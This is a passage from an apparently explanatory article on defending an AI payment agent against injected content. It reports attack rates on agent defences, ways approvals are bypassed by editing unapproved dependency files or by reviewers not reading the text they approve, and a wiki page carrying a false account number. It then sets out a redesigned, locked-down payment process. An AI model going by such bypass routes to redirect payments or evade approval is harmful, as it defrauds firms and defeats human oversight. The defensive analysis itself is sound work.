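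Much of APPA's usefulness comes from these ways around a block. On 20 multi-step office tasks, an agent using GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 35.0% without the suggested steps and 56.5% without the branches. No attack succeeded in any of these versions, or in any of the 1,320 runs of the full system across two benchmarks and three models.

Agents using two FIDES configurations completed 36–46% of the same office tasks and allowed 26–35% of attacks. This comparison is less informative than it looks because the APPA team wrote both FIDES policies and left out several restrictions that the tasks tested, such as exact recipients and a required order of steps.

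Approval of a single action has to cover everything the action depends on. Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, describes a software project where editing one line in a file other than the one the reviewer had approved let high-risk changes through without a person's approval. A check on the approved file found nothing wrong because that file was unchanged. At the manufacturer, a clerk might approve "pay this invoice to the account on the supplier list", and someone might then change the list before the payment runs. The approval should therefore cover the version of the list that the clerk saw.

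Hossen found that when an approval was tied to every file the run reads, about one change in ten required asking for approval again. He also asked coding agents to identify those files, and their answers varied from run to run. Ordinary software should therefore determine what the approval covers, for example from the payment system's record of its inputs.

The firm also has to keep the number of approvals low enough for people to read them. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) points out that if reviewers approve text without reading it, an attacker who can write that text can in effect publish it. The paper's partial remedy is a program that compares each draft with the previous version and flags any change that widens someone's permissions. A similar program could flag changed account numbers in a payment run. According to Jiang and colleagues, PerMIT requires the user to accept each displayed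 value separately, even in a batch. For a run of 60 payments, the user would have to check 60 account numbers, most of them unchanged from last month.

### The redesigned agent

The manufacturer can avoid much of this work by taking the account number out of the agent's hands. A payment would then go through these steps:

1. The agent passes the invoice to a quarantined model, which may return only an order number, an invoice number and an amount.
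2. Ordinary software finds the purchase order and takes the supplier's identity from it.
3. The software looks up that supplier's account number in the supplier list.
4. It checks that the order, the delivery note and the invoice agree, and that nobody has already paid the invoice.
5. If everything matches and the payment is due, the software issues a single-use permission for that exact payment, and the agent makes it.

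The false account number on the wiki never enters the process, so the 2,000 people who can edit that page cannot affect where the money goes. The firm needs precise labels for only a few records. It also needs a rule that two finance staff must agree to any change to the supplier list, so none of the four editors can redirect a payment alone.

The agent can still use less trusted text for many tasks. It can answer questions about invoices, follow up on late deliveries and look up a warehouse's opening hours on the wiki. It can also sort finance tickets and draft replies, with a warning beside anything from an unchecked source. If the wiki and the supplier list give different account numbers, the agent can tell finance, since the wiki may be more recent. The mismatch shouldn't hold up the payment, because any employee could then delay a supplier's money by editing the page.

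People handle new suppliers and changed bank details. Aisha phones the supplier on a number from the signed contract, and Ben approves the change after seeing her record of the call. If the firm pays 1,500 invoices a month and 2% involve a new supplier or a changed account, that means 30 calls a month. Accounts staff probably spend longer on invoices that have no purchase order or don't match the delivery note.
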